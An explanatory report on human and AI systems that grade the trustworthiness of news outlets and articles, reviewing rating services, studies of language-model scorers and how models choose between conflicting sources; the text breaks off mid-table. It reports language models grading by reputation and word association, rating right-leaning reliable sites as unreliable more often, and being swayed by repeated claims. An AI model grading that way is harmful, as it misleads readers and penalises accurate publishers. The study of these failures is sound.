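# Societal risks of AI systems that grade the trustworthiness of news and sources

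## What a trust grade is and who issues one

A trust grade is a score or label for how far a news outlet, an article or a claim deserves belief. A scorer is whoever issues the grade, whether a company with human analysts or an AI system. The business grew while public confidence in the press was falling. Columbia Journalism Review's *Bias Busters* (2025) cites Pew Research Center polls in which the share of US adults with at least some trust in national news organisations fell from 76 percent in 2016 to 56 percent in 2025. AllSides, one of the earliest scoring companies, started in 2012, and NewsGuard started in 2018. Both relied on people to read and grade the news. Since 2023, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have taken over a growing share of that reading. Customers now include advertisers and AI companies as well as readers.

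A trust grade can apply to a whole outlet, a single article or, in some tools, an individual claim or sentence. A high grade at one level guarantees little at the level below. Microsoft points out in its guidance for teachers that the Seattle Times has a 100 percent rating from NewsGuard but still runs opinion pieces, which students have to recognise for themselves.

The scales differ too. Reliability scales concern accuracy, sourcing and openness about who is behind the text. Lean scales place an outlet or article between left and right. The makers of a newer group of tools claim to measure manipulation, by which they mean things like emotional language and omitted facts. A lean score is not strictly a trust grade, since an article can favour one party and still be entirely accurate. AllSides tells readers on its *Media Bias* page that "Center does not mean better!" The word "bias" also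 covers several different quantities. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), 354 US participants rated news articles from a pool of 300 using randomly assigned definitions. Three standard definitions of biased language (slanted word choice, grammar that hides or shifts who did what, and demeaning labels) produced significantly different average scores for the same articles.

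### The human rating services

NewsGuard's analysts score a website on nine pass-fail criteria worth 100 points in total. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* gives 22 points for avoiding false or egregiously misleading content, 18 for responsible reporting, 12.5 each for correcting errors and for separating news from opinion, and 10 for honest headlines. The remaining 25 points are for disclosing owners, advertising, editors and authors. Analysts ask a publisher for comment before they publish a failing mark.

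All-or-nothing marking has some odd effects. Failing NewsGuard's criterion on false content is also a listed ground for failing the one on responsible reporting, so a site that publishes false content loses 40 points. If it passes everything else, it scores 60, the lowest score in the band NewsGuard calls "Credible with Exceptions". Such a site will often fail on corrections too, which lowers its score to 47.5 and its rating to "Proceed with Caution".

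Media Bias/Fact Check, a US site that rates outlets worldwide, scores political lean and factual accuracy separately, then uses both in a credibility rating. Its *Methodology* requires a sample of at least ten headlines and five full stories per outlet. Reviewers place the outlet between −10 (left) and +10 (right), mostly on its economic and social positions, and give it a separate factual score in which failed fact checks count for 40 percent. The credibility rating adds up points for factual record, closeness to the political centre, traffic and age. A small, new outlet with a "High" factual record and a clear lean to either side gets 3 points for facts and 1 for bias, and its total of 4 out of 10 means medium credibility. A centrist outlet with the same factual record, heavy traffic and a ten-year history gets 9. The credibility grade therefore partly measures lean and size, which is not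 apparent from the label alone.

Ad Fontes Media, the Colorado company behind the Media Bias Chart, has a panel of three analysts read each article: one from the left, one from the centre and one from the right. According to *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026), each analyst scores reliability from 0 to 64 and bias from −42 to +42. If the three scores fall within eight points of each other, the company averages them. If not, the analysts discuss their scores, and a second panel takes the article if they cannot agree. A website needs 15 rated articles for a full outlet grade. Articles that score below 24 on reliability, which the company considers a problem, lower that grade more than they would in a simple average.

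AllSides rates only political lean. It combines panels of trained reviewers with blind surveys, in which ordinary readers judge text without knowing its source. AllSides (2026) introduced a quicker method in February, in which six reviewers independently rate 15 headlines and 7 articles from an outlet. When AllSides first used this method, it moved The Bulwark, a political news site, from "Lean Right" to "Left", three steps on a five-point scale. Either the old grade was badly out of date or the grade depends heavily on the method, and one case is not enough to tell which.

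Ground News is an aggregator that draws on more than 40,000 outlets and shows how coverage of each story splits between left, centre and right. It has no raters of its own. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Business of Balance* (2025), it takes its lean ratings from AllSides, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes, and its factuality ratings from the last two. The factuality ratings are behind a paywall, so most of its readers see only the lean ratings.

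### Language models as scorers

Automatic grading is older than chatbots. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) mentions earlier work by Ye and Skiena, who ranked 50,000 news sources by reporting bias, reputation among peers and popularity on social media. Computers did poorly at grading the content of a single article. Duncan Watts, a computational social scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI-Powered Bias Detector Transforms News Analysis* that methods for doing this at scale did not work well enough until the language models of late 2022.

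In August 2023, Ad Fontes became the first established rater to announce its own AI scoring model, trained on about 70,000 pieces that its panels had scored. In *Ad Fontes Media Debuts AI Technology to Rate News Sources*, founder Vanessa Otero presented it as a blend of AI and human work, because AI alone was not accurate enough and humans alone were not "scalable enough". By July 2026 the model was scoring about 150,000 articles a day. The company checks it against fresh panel scores, which serve as reference ratings (human expert ratings used to test an AI scorer). Otero and colleagues report an average gap of about four points on both scales. They consider that quite accurate, since human analysts differ from one another with a standard deviation of about three. But four points is half the width of one of the chart's reliability categories, so an article that a panel would score at 26,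 as ordinary opinion, can easily get a 22 from the model, which the company treats as a reliability problem. The average also doesn't show how often the model makes much larger errors, such as fifteen points.

The Media Bias Detector at the University of Pennsylvania uses general-purpose models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions in place of special training. As Haider, Tohidi and colleagues describe in *The Media Bias Detector* (2025), software captures the homepages of major publishers five times a day and picks out the most prominent articles. The model, which is not told the publisher, then labels each article's topic, tone, type and political lean and writes an explanation that people can check. Trained annotators review a random sample every day. The tool started with ten publishers in June 2024 and had 21 a year later. PennMAP, the project that runs it, declines to use it for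 trust grades in the strict sense and says it will neither "attempt to divine the 'truth'" nor rank publications by bias. The tool was still running in 2026, when a student team was studying how to bring it to market.

Other tools let a reader grade an article on demand. AllSides' Bias Checker combines GPT-4o with the company's own rating process. The reader pastes in a link and, according to AllSides, gets an estimated lean and examples of slanted text within seconds. Browser extensions give numerical scores for trust itself. The Chrome Web Store listing for *Logos*, dated March 2026, advertises instant trust scores for "every article, source, and claim on the web". The store's listing for *Truscope* advertises a score from 0 to 100 and flags on the sentences that influenced it. Truespire Systems' *PRUUF Score* combines eight measures, including manipulation and omission, and shows the claims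 it checked. These products show how easy it has become to issue trust scores, though their audiences are tiny so far. PRUUF's page listed one user in September 2026, and Low Tide Labs' *Bias Bot*, which runs on GPT, had 31.

Readers can also ask a general chatbot whether a website deserves trust, without installing an extension. They will get a confident paragraph, typically based on no fixed criteria and with no chance for the publisher to reply. Media Bias/Fact Check, by contrast, uses AI only for copyediting and has people make every rating, according to its methodology, last updated in August 2026.

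### The argument from scale

The case for automation starts with coverage, the share of items that a scorer has assessed. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* listed 9,850 active sources in July 2026. AllSides has rated more than 2,400, and NewsGuard had reached 38,742 by February, including 12,765 websites. These totals took years to reach and consist mostly of outlet grades based on small samples. The gap in coverage is far wider for articles. Ad Fontes's panels produced 94,600 ratings between 2019 and July 2026, and its model now scores more than that in a day. At five minutes a reading, three-person panels would need 37,500 working hours to rate one day of the model's output, and the company has 40 analysts.

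Readers' attention is concentrated on some publishers, so a rater can be useful without covering them all. NewsGuard claims on its *News Reliability Ratings* page that the publishers it has rated account for more than 95 percent of online engagement with news. If that is right, the publishers it hasn't rated hardly matter to a typical reader.

Unrated sites matter more when software, rather than a person, chooses the pages. An average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites, more than three times the number NewsGuard has rated, according to an industry study cited in NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). A chatbot that searches the web can also pull an answer from a page almost nobody visits. New sites also appear in batches. Media Bias/Fact Check has documented more than 1,000 from politically connected networks, many of them imitations of local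 newspapers. Even for a famous outlet, a single grade misses variation in its coverage. *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Wall Street Journal, whose coverage might look neutral overall while leaning Republican on immigration and slightly Democratic on the environment.

For most articles and most new sites, the realistic alternative to a machine's grade is no grade at all. This is the strongest form of the argument for AI scorers, and it sets a fairly low standard. A scorer need not match a careful panel; it only has to leave people better off than they would be with no grade. Whether it does depends on how it errs. The systems with the best evidence behind them do the least for unknown sites. Ad Fontes's model scores new articles only from outlets that its analysts have already rated, which leaves a website that appeared last week to general-purpose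 models.

### Grades that readers see and grades that they do not

A visible grade is a label that the reader sees next to the item. NewsGuard's browser extension puts a score beside links in search results and social feeds. It used to show a red or green mark, and NewsGuard says in its *Note to Users* that it switched to a number to add nuance. In 2026 the company extended the scores to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. According to NewsGuard, a subscriber whose answer relies on TASS, the Russian state news agency, sees a score of 15 out of 100 in the chat window. Publishers can also label their own work. KTLA reported that the Los Angeles Times attached an AI analysis to its opinion pieces.

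Some trust grades are invisible to readers and are applied before they see any content. A platform can use such a grade to rank or filter posts, an advertiser to decide which sites to pay, and an AI company to decide which pages an answer may draw on. Much of the trade in grades is for uses like these. Ad Fontes sells its machine scores to companies that make decisions "at the page level", and NewsGuard says leading AI companies and search engines use its data. NewsGuard's lawsuit against the US Federal Trade Commission centres on the use of grades in advertising.

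The same grade can be shown to readers or used out of their sight, with different effects. Readers who see a grade can ignore it, or look up the reasons and disagree. A hidden grade changes what there is to read and who can afford to publish it, and readers can't dispute a grade they don't see. AI answers mix the two uses. A score beside a cited source covers only a page that made it into the answer, and readers don't see which pages the chatbot passed over.

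Researchers mostly measure the success of visible grades by discernment, which is how much more a reader believes (or shares) true items than false ones. Suppose a reader sees ten true and ten false headlines, first without grades and then under two grading schemes.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discernment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No grades | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 60% − 40% = 20 points |
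| Scheme A | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 60% − 20% = 40 points |
| Scheme B | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 40% − 20% = 20 points |

Both schemes halve belief in false headlines. Scheme A does this by helping readers tell true headlines from false ones, while Scheme B makes readers more suspicious of all headlines and leaves their ability to tell the two apart unchanged.

Discernment gives true and false items equal weight, but real news diets may be far from evenly split. In a feed of 95 true items and 5 false ones, the reader without grades wrongly doubts 38 true items and wrongly believes 2 false ones, which makes 40 mistakes. Under Scheme B, the same reader has the same level of discernment but makes 58 mistakes, doubting 57 true items and believing 1 false one.

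## What would make a trust grade correct

Whether a trust grade is correct depends on what it measures, and a single number often combines four different things. Factual accuracy is whether the statements are true. Procedure is how an outlet works, for example whether it corrects errors and discloses its owners. Political lean is the side its wording and choice of subjects favour. Manipulation is leaving readers with a belief that the facts don't support, through emotional language, suggestive framing or omission. An article or outlet can fail on only one of the four.

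| Item | Accurate | Sound procedure | No lean | No manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful newspaper report with a wrong casualty figure, corrected the next day | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency story on an anonymous site that never corrects errors | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Partisan column with correct figures and a fair account of the other side | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| True headline that omits the one fact readers need | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

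If a scorer weights the four components equally, every item gets 75 out of 100, so readers can't tell from the scores which item is false.

NewsGuard's 100-point total combines its components in much the same way, and researchers often reduce it to a yes or no. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, for instance, counts every site scoring below 60 as unreliable. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) also relies on NewsGuard scores but states that they measure a source's credibility under a set of criteria, not the accuracy of individual articles.

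The components are not fully independent either. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) cite a PolitiFact article that called a claim by Donald Trump about unemployment "absolutely nonsense". Because the claim was false, they don't count the phrase as bias. If the claim had been true, the phrase would have been loaded language. A scorer that measures bias from wording alone will therefore penalise some writers for accurate statements.

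### Four hard cases

Suppose a state broadcaster publishes 1,000 articles a month, 50 of them about a war its government is fighting. Half of the war stories are false and everything else is accurate. Its overall accuracy is 97.5 percent, but that figure would mislead anyone who came for news of the war. Under NewsGuard's pass-fail criteria, the outlet could lose 40 points for the war stories, and the lower score would also apply to its football results. No single outlet grade serves both people who read it for war news and people who read it for football, so the scorer would have to grade by subject.

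For a local news site that opened last month, the correct grade is "unknown". In practice, unknown sites tend to get low grades. Media Bias/Fact Check awards credibility points for traffic and age, and Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) note in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* that people overwhelmingly distrust publishers they don't recognise, which penalises accurate outlets that are new or specialised. Reading a few articles can fail to reveal an unreliable site. If a quarter of the site's stories were false, a random sample of five would contain none of them 24 percent of the time, and a sample of ten about 6 percent of the time. Media Bias/Fact Check may read only five full stories. It also counts failed fact checks, but a new site is unlikely to have any.

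Sometimes a low-rated outlet is the only one to report a true story. The outlet's low grade can still be correct, because it describes how reliable its articles usually are, but grading the article "false" would be a mistake. Automated fact-checking is poorly suited to grading such articles because it looks for confirmation elsewhere. The system that Eldifrawi and colleagues built searches Google for evidence, and its "mixed" category includes articles that combine accurate statements with unverifiable ones. A web search can almost never verify a true exclusive on the day it appears, because no other outlet has reported it yet. "Unconfirmed" would be a correct grade, provided that the scorer checks the story again later.

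The hardest case is an article that misleads by selection even though every sentence in it is true. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2023) discusses a Washington Post headline from November 2022, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true, and the newspaper later changed it. Suppose 900,000 people in a city of a million are vaccinated and 180 of them die of covid, while 100 of the 100,000 unvaccinated people do. The vaccinated then account for 64 percent of covid deaths, although their risk of dying is a fifth of that of the unvaccinated.

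Misleading headlines can do more harm than outright falsehoods. Jennifer Allen, David Rand and Duncan Watts tested 130 vaccine headlines in randomised experiments and used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that were widely viewed on Facebook early in the vaccine rollout. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports their estimate that unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as misinformation flagged by fact-checkers. The flagged items were more persuasive per view but received only 0.3 percent of the views. The most viewed link, a mainstream article about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, had 54.9 million views. Its text acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but its headline implied otherwise. The estimate extrapolates from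 survey answers and doesn't count people who refused a vaccine. Even without it, the gap in views is large, and low grades for unreliable outlets would not have affected the most viewed story, because it came from a mainstream outlet.

Grading an article's selection of facts is difficult because every article leaves things out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a language model to classify omissions in 500 English and 500 Chinese articles. Misinformation more often lacked relevant comparisons and the views of people with a stake in the story, while genuine news more often left out complexity. The covid headline lacked a comparison. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) offers one way to test for such omissions, by checking news previews against their full context. This can catch a headline that misrepresents its article, but not an article that omits the crucial fact altogether.

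Part of the problem is also how people use an article. Goel and colleagues studied links shared by a panel of 1.6 million US Twitter users. Among articles from the same mainstream outlets, those that people shared alongside fake news were more likely than the rest to contain story lines common in false news. People can use an accurate and fair report to support a misleading story, and it's hard to see how a grade attached to the article could reflect that.

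### From the outlet to the article

If 20 percent of a low-rated outlet's stories are false, a reader who rejects them all is wrong about 80 percent of them, compared with 20 percent for a reader who believes them all. The low grade is still informative, since a high-rated outlet might get only 2 percent wrong, but any given story is more likely to be true than false. Rejecting everything makes sense only if believing a false story does more than four times as much harm as dismissing a true one, as it may with medical advice. Readers can also suspend judgement, or skip the outlet because they can get the same news elsewhere, without concluding that the story is false.

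Real differences between outlets can be smaller than in this example. *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) matched medical articles to claims that fact-checkers had examined. Among matches from unreliable sources, 22 percent were false and 17 percent true; among those from reliable sources, 17 percent were false and 20 percent true. The rest were unknown. The odds of falsehood were therefore only about 1.5 times as high for unreliable sources. Fact-checkers tend to pick doubtful claims, so these are not typical error rates for either group, but they suggest that knowing the source may help little in judging a disputed claim.

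One reason for the overlap is that outlets that want to spread false stories also need true ones. Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2024), in *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, asked 1,000 Americans to rate the accuracy of headlines from 20 mainstream and 20 misinformation sites. Mainstream headlines scored higher on average, but many headlines from misinformation sites scored above many mainstream ones. In their mathematical model, a successful misinformation site publishes more true stories when it loses readers and more false ones when they return. If real sites behave like this, a grade based on a month when an outlet published mostly true stories will be too generous once it publishes more false ones.

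An outlet grade is most useful before anyone has examined the article. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) labels posts on X by their source because no verdict on a post's claim exists when the platform first recommends it. Outlet grades are also useful for comparing large sets of links, where individual errors partly cancel out. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings this way and found that AI search cited more low-credibility sources than traditional search.

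For a single article, the outlet grade works as a prior, meaning an estimate made before seeing specific evidence. At the outlet with 20 percent false stories, the odds that a story is true start at 4 to 1. Suppose the article links to an authentic court document that supports its main claim, and that 60 percent of true stories but only 5 percent of false ones have such support. The evidence is 12 times as likely if the story is true, so the odds rise to 48 to 1, or 98 percent. That is almost the same as the 49 to 1 odds for an average story from the outlet with 2 percent false stories. Strong evidence about the article should therefore override the outlet grade, and the grade should count for more when the evidence is thin.

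A reader who sees grades for both an article and its outlet can easily count the outlet's reputation twice, because the article grade may already reflect that reputation if the scorer knew the publisher. The publisher's name does add some information, though. When Allen and colleagues showed lay raters the publisher as well as the headline and opening lines, the raters' correlation with professional fact-checkers rose by 0.03 to 0.06.

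### Working back from articles to outlets

In July 2026, Eldifrawi and colleagues tested the opposite inference, whether signals from articles improve outlet ratings. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check rated a third of the outlets low in credibility, a third medium and a third high. A language model, Llama 3.3, judged each article's factuality, political bias, use of propaganda and the honesty of its title, without access to the outlet's name. The system gave newer articles more weight, so an article from the outlet's latest year counted fully, one from the year before counted half, and one from nine years before the latest counted a tenth. A decision tree, a branching set of simple rules, then turned the weighted share of articles with each judgment into an outlet grade.

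Weighting by date raised agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check's factuality ratings from 90 to 95 percent, and with its credibility ratings from 83 to 88 percent. GPT-5.5, which rated outlets from at most five articles each, matched the credibility ratings only 59 percent of the time. The system reached 92 percent on 60 outlets whose articles all appeared after Llama 3.3's release, half of them new sites. That is encouraging for a local site with no record, once it has published enough. In the error analysis, the system made no errors on outlets with eight or more articles. But it rated Fox News highly credible from one neutral, factual article, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates the outlet's credibility as low.

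Weighting reduced errors in the factuality test from nine outlets to four, a modest gain in absolute terms. All of these figures measure agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check. The study is therefore good evidence that software can reproduce an expert outlet grade from articles, but it doesn't show whether the expert grade is right.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Human raters agree fairly well about outlets. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings that together covered 11,520 websites. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. These correlations measure agreement about the outlets' relative standing, and the scores themselves differ a good deal. The news site Common Dreams scored 0.03 out of 1 with a panel of professional fact-checkers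 and 0.75 with Media Bias/Fact Check.

Agreement about articles is weaker. Allen and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers research 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. The fact-checkers' ratings of accuracy correlated at 0.62 on average, and at 0.56 for political articles. All three chose the same verdict for 49 percent of the articles. By contrast, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) found only one conflict between Snopes and PolitiFact in 749 matching claims, after adjusting for minor differences in their scales. The difference in task probably explains much of the gap, because a specific claim that two organisations both chose to check is easier to settle than a whole article that an algorithm flagged.

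Ordinary readers can match the experts if enough of them take part. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 outlets, and gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight. The combined ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers. In one survey, according to *Study shows audience judgments can identify online misinformation* (2019), Democrats gave mainstream outlets 2.9 out of 5 and Republicans gave them 2.3, but both gave hyperpartisan sites 1.8. Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren't great at judging news sources* (2019) quotes the caveat that the agreement came largely from low ratings for fake and hyperpartisan sites, and that lay people and fact-checkers disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. Allen and colleagues later found that balanced groups can also match fact-checkers on individual articles. Eight lay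 ratings per article, based on the headline, opening lines and publisher, correlated with the fact-checkers' ratings at 0.58, which was statistically indistinguishable from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another.

The crowd's outlet ratings are less reassuring, because the crowd was right about bad sites largely because most people had never heard of them. Columbia Journalism Review's *New study finds trust in traditional media (mostly) transcends partisanship* (2019) reports that people who didn't know a site gave it low ratings that roughly matched the experts', while those who knew the fake and hyperpartisan sites trusted them far more. Republicans familiar with hyperpartisan sites even trusted them slightly more than mainstream ones. People who distrust unfamiliar sites would also give a good new site a low rating.

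Raters can agree because they see the same truth or because they share the same error. We can model each rating as the sum of the outlet's true quality, an error that all raters share, and an error of the rater's own, all three unrelated. If their variances are 400, 100 and 100, two raters' scores correlate at 0.83, and each rater's scores correlate with true quality at 0.82. If true quality instead has a variance of 100 and the shared error 400, the raters still correlate at 0.83, but their correlation with true quality drops to 0.41. Nobody who sees only the ratings can tell the two cases apart. Averaging more raters doesn't help, because it shrinks only their individual errors. The same limits apply to agreement among AI models.

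The ratings can share errors in several ways. One of Lin's six sets, the Iffy index of unreliable sites, takes its entries from Media Bias/Fact Check's low credibility ratings, so those two sets are not independent. Raters may also react to the same cues, such as an unfamiliar name, or share a political bias, as critics of the reference ratings allege. Lin and colleagues accept that a bias common to all six sets would remain in their combined score, but argue that experts who use different criteria and still produce similar rankings are probably detecting real differences. That argument is persuasive when comparing Reuters with Infowars, but much less so for outlets in the middle, where the raters disagree.

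To test the grades directly, researchers would draw random articles from each outlet and have people who don't know the publisher check them against documents and events. Checking 25 articles from each of the 11,520 websites would take 288,000 fact-checks, about 13 times as many as *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* collected from Snopes and PolitiFact combined.

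## How language models arrive at a grade

A language model can grade an outlet from its name alone, from a sample of its text, or from many smaller judgements that software combines into one. Researchers have tested all three designs, which often give the same outlet the same grade but fail on different outlets because they use different evidence.

### From the name alone

The simplest design gives the model an outlet's name or web address and asks for a grade. The model sees none of the outlet's articles, so the grade depends on what its training data contained about the outlet, possibly including published expert ratings. *DREAM* (2026), a method for evaluating AI-written research reports, grades sources this way. Software reduces each link in a report to its domain, and a model scores the domain's authority from 1 to 10. Social media platforms get 1 to 3, so an eyewitness's post gets a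 low score whatever it contains.

For a famous outlet, a model's memory may be better evidence than a handful of articles, because it can reflect years of coverage. But it contains nothing that happened after training, such as a change of owner, and very little about obscure sites. Eldifrawi and colleagues published some of the explanations that Llama 3.3, which Meta released in late 2024, gave for its grades. Llama rated the site "gooddaytemple" low because it had no information that the site was reputable. Media Bias/Fact Check also rates the site low, so the grade was correct, but the same reasoning would give every good new site a low grade. Llama also got the grade wrong for "witneygazette", which Media Bias/Fact Check rates high, after inferring from the name that the site covered local news, sports and events.

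Language models can judge an outlet's political lean from its name much better than they can judge its accuracy. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to place outlets on Media Bias/Fact Check's scales, which the researchers had simplified to three levels. Llama 3 70B did best on factuality, matching 56.5 percent of the ratings, slightly below the 57.1 percent it would have matched by answering "high" for every outlet. The same model matched 87 percent of the ratings for political lean.

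### From the text

Text gives the model evidence other than reputation, and written criteria make the grade easier to check. In *SourceBench* (2026), a model gives web pages cited in AI answers scores from 1 to 5 on a list of criteria. Some criteria are nearly mechanical. A page no more than a year old gets full marks for its date, and a page under 300 characters loses marks for relevance unless it is a concise factual answer. Accuracy is much harder to judge from the page itself. The text shows whether an article names its sources and how emotional its language is, but not whether the people quoted said those things, what the article leaves out, or whether the outlet corrected its past mistakes.

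Mujahid and colleagues also tried grading outlets from their articles. They collected five articles per outlet, had a model summarise each one, obtained a grade from each summary and took the most common grade. Llama 3 70B matched 68 percent of the factuality ratings this way, nearly 12 points more than with the name alone. The real gain was probably about 7 points, because the two tests used different mixes of outlets. Judging by the published figures, the article test used only 100 outlets, split almost equally between the three levels, whereas 57 percent of the outlets in the name-only test had a high rating. With an equal split, the model would have matched about 61 percent of the ratings from the name alone.

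For political lean, adding the articles lowered the match from 87 to 75 percent. A single article is often weak evidence of an outlet's overall politics, and a summary can lose the slanted wording that would have revealed them. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026) uses much the same method and shortens articles to 250–300 words before grading. In both studies the prompt also named the outlet, so the model could still draw on the outlet's reputation.

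### From many small judgements

Some AI scorers imitate human analysts by splitting the task of grading an outlet into several questions. Mujahid and colleagues wrote 18 questions about each outlet. Twelve were about its stance on people, countries and issues, such as Trump, Russia and gun control, and six were about how factual its reporting was. To assess political lean, they also used Media Bias/Fact Check's definitions of left and right positions in 16 policy areas. GPT-3.5 answered each question separately, without searching the web or reading any articles. A second program, trained on outlets with known ratings, then turned the answers into a grade.

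On outlets outside its training set, this system matched 80.6 percent of the factuality ratings and 93.5 percent of the lean ratings. The main reason for this large improvement may be training rather than the smaller questions, because the second program learned from thousands of examples of Media Bias/Fact Check's grading, while the models in the simpler tests had none. The expert definitions covered only lean, so the factuality result depends on questions the researchers wrote themselves. The system was less accurate for unpopular outlets and for outlets outside the United States, as one would expect when a model answers from memory.

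An agent, meaning a model that can use software tools, can collect fresh evidence instead.

### Six models, two rating services and fifty readers

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared the grades that language models gave news sites from their names, from their homepages and when working as agents. In the main test, six models from 2024 and early 2025 graded 2,286 English-language sites from their homepage text. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. The researchers asked them whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

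The models identified 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sites but were less accurate on reliable ones. GPT-4o mini called 32 percent of the reliable sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. On the 916 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, the models were often over 90 percent accurate for sites with low or high credibility. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the medium-credibility sites unreliable, partly because the yes-or-no question had no middle option. Among sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, all the models called right-leaning sites unreliable more often than others. Loru and colleagues attribute this to training data in which extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together, rather than to a partisan preference.

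The best evidence that reputation drives the grades is that the models still mostly agreed with NewsGuard when given only a site's web address, without its homepage. Agreement was measured by F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 without the homepage and 0.86 with it, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79.

Loru and colleagues also asked the models for keywords. The models justified "reliable" grades with terms for neutrality, transparency and factual reporting, and "unreliable" grades with terms such as "misinformation" and "conspiracy". The words they marked as decisive on unreliable homepages included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Keywords that summarised the homepages were similar for reliable and unreliable sites, which suggests that the two groups cover similar subjects in different ways.

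The researchers take this as a sign that models grade by word association. The evidence is fairly weak, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its grade. Unreliable sites may also write about the "deep state" more often, which would make the phrase a fair clue. A stronger test would replace such words in otherwise identical pages and check whether the grade changed.

To compare AI with lay readers, Loru and colleagues built a team of agents on another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. One agent chose five of six criteria and ranked them, and two more fetched the outlet's homepage and up to two articles. Five others each scored one criterion from 1 to 5, and a final agent gave the verdict. Fifty Italian-speaking volunteers without expertise followed the same steps. On 27 Italian outlets, the agents identified every unreliable one but had trouble recognizing the reliable ones, while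 the volunteers' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rated as unreliable 77 percent of the outlets that the volunteers considered reliable.

Nearly all the agents and volunteers ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured openness about ownership, which professional fact-checkers also value, and the volunteers favoured tone and quality of writing. The size of these differences is very uncertain because the study covered only 27 outlets and one model. The agents also read only the outlet's own pages, while a professional would look beyond those pages to judge accuracy and ownership. The agent that scored factual accuracy had no outside source to compare with the articles, and the agent that scored ownership saw only what the site disclosed about itself.

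### Whether the process matters if the grade is right

Loru and colleagues call their finding "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible output replaces verification. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops the idea, arguing that language models continue patterns in text and don't form beliefs about the world, so relying on them produces "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". The term therefore covers both how a model produces a grade and the situation of the people who use it.

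One objection is that a reader only needs the grade to be right. Researchers who ran a similar test wrote in Scientific American that human readers also rely on reputation, considering whether an outlet has a history of careful reporting or of exaggeration. And models can do more than recall reputations, since the system that Eldifrawi and colleagues built graded even new outlets well without seeing their names. The name-only result in Loru's study shows that models can grade without reading, but reading may still improve their grades.

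How a scorer arrives at a grade still matters, because it determines which outlets the scorer gets wrong, and an average can hide those errors. Suppose a scorer that works from memory is right about 95 percent of well-known outlets and 55 percent of obscure ones. On a test set with nine well-known outlets for every obscure one, it is right 91 percent of the time. On a list where half the sites are obscure, it is right 75 percent of the time. Nobody could have predicted that drop from the test result alone.

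Grading from memory fails when an outlet changes. If a new owner fills a respected local newspaper with invented stories, the newspaper keeps its good grade at least until someone trains a new model. Grading from memory also fails for new sites and for impostors that copy a trusted name. Grading by word associations fails for a good outlet that investigates conspiracy theories, because its articles contain the same words as articles on the sites that promote them. It also fails for a false story written in the sober style of a news agency. Checking the claims could reveal the mistake in each of these cases, so epistemia is a real problem for them, but it hardly matters for a large outlet that has changed little in ten years.

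### When sources disagree

When a chatbot answers from search results, its sources often contradict each other, and the one it follows has in effect received the higher trust grade. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied these choices with fictional facts and sources, so that the models could not rely on memory. They used 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's date of birth, and asked 13 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 which version was right.

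The measure is how much an answer's probability changes when source names are added to the tables. For example, a model might give one date a probability of 50 percent when no sources are named, and 60 percent when that date is attributed to a government agency and the rival date to a social media user. The agency's advantage is then 10 percentage points. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both private individuals and social media users. Agencies ranked highest overall. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also had an advantage.

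Repetition could reverse this order. The researchers set a government agency against social media users and presented the users' version in three ways.

| Presentation of the social media version | Average shift towards it |
| --- | --- |
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 34 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |
| One table that names both users | 6 points |

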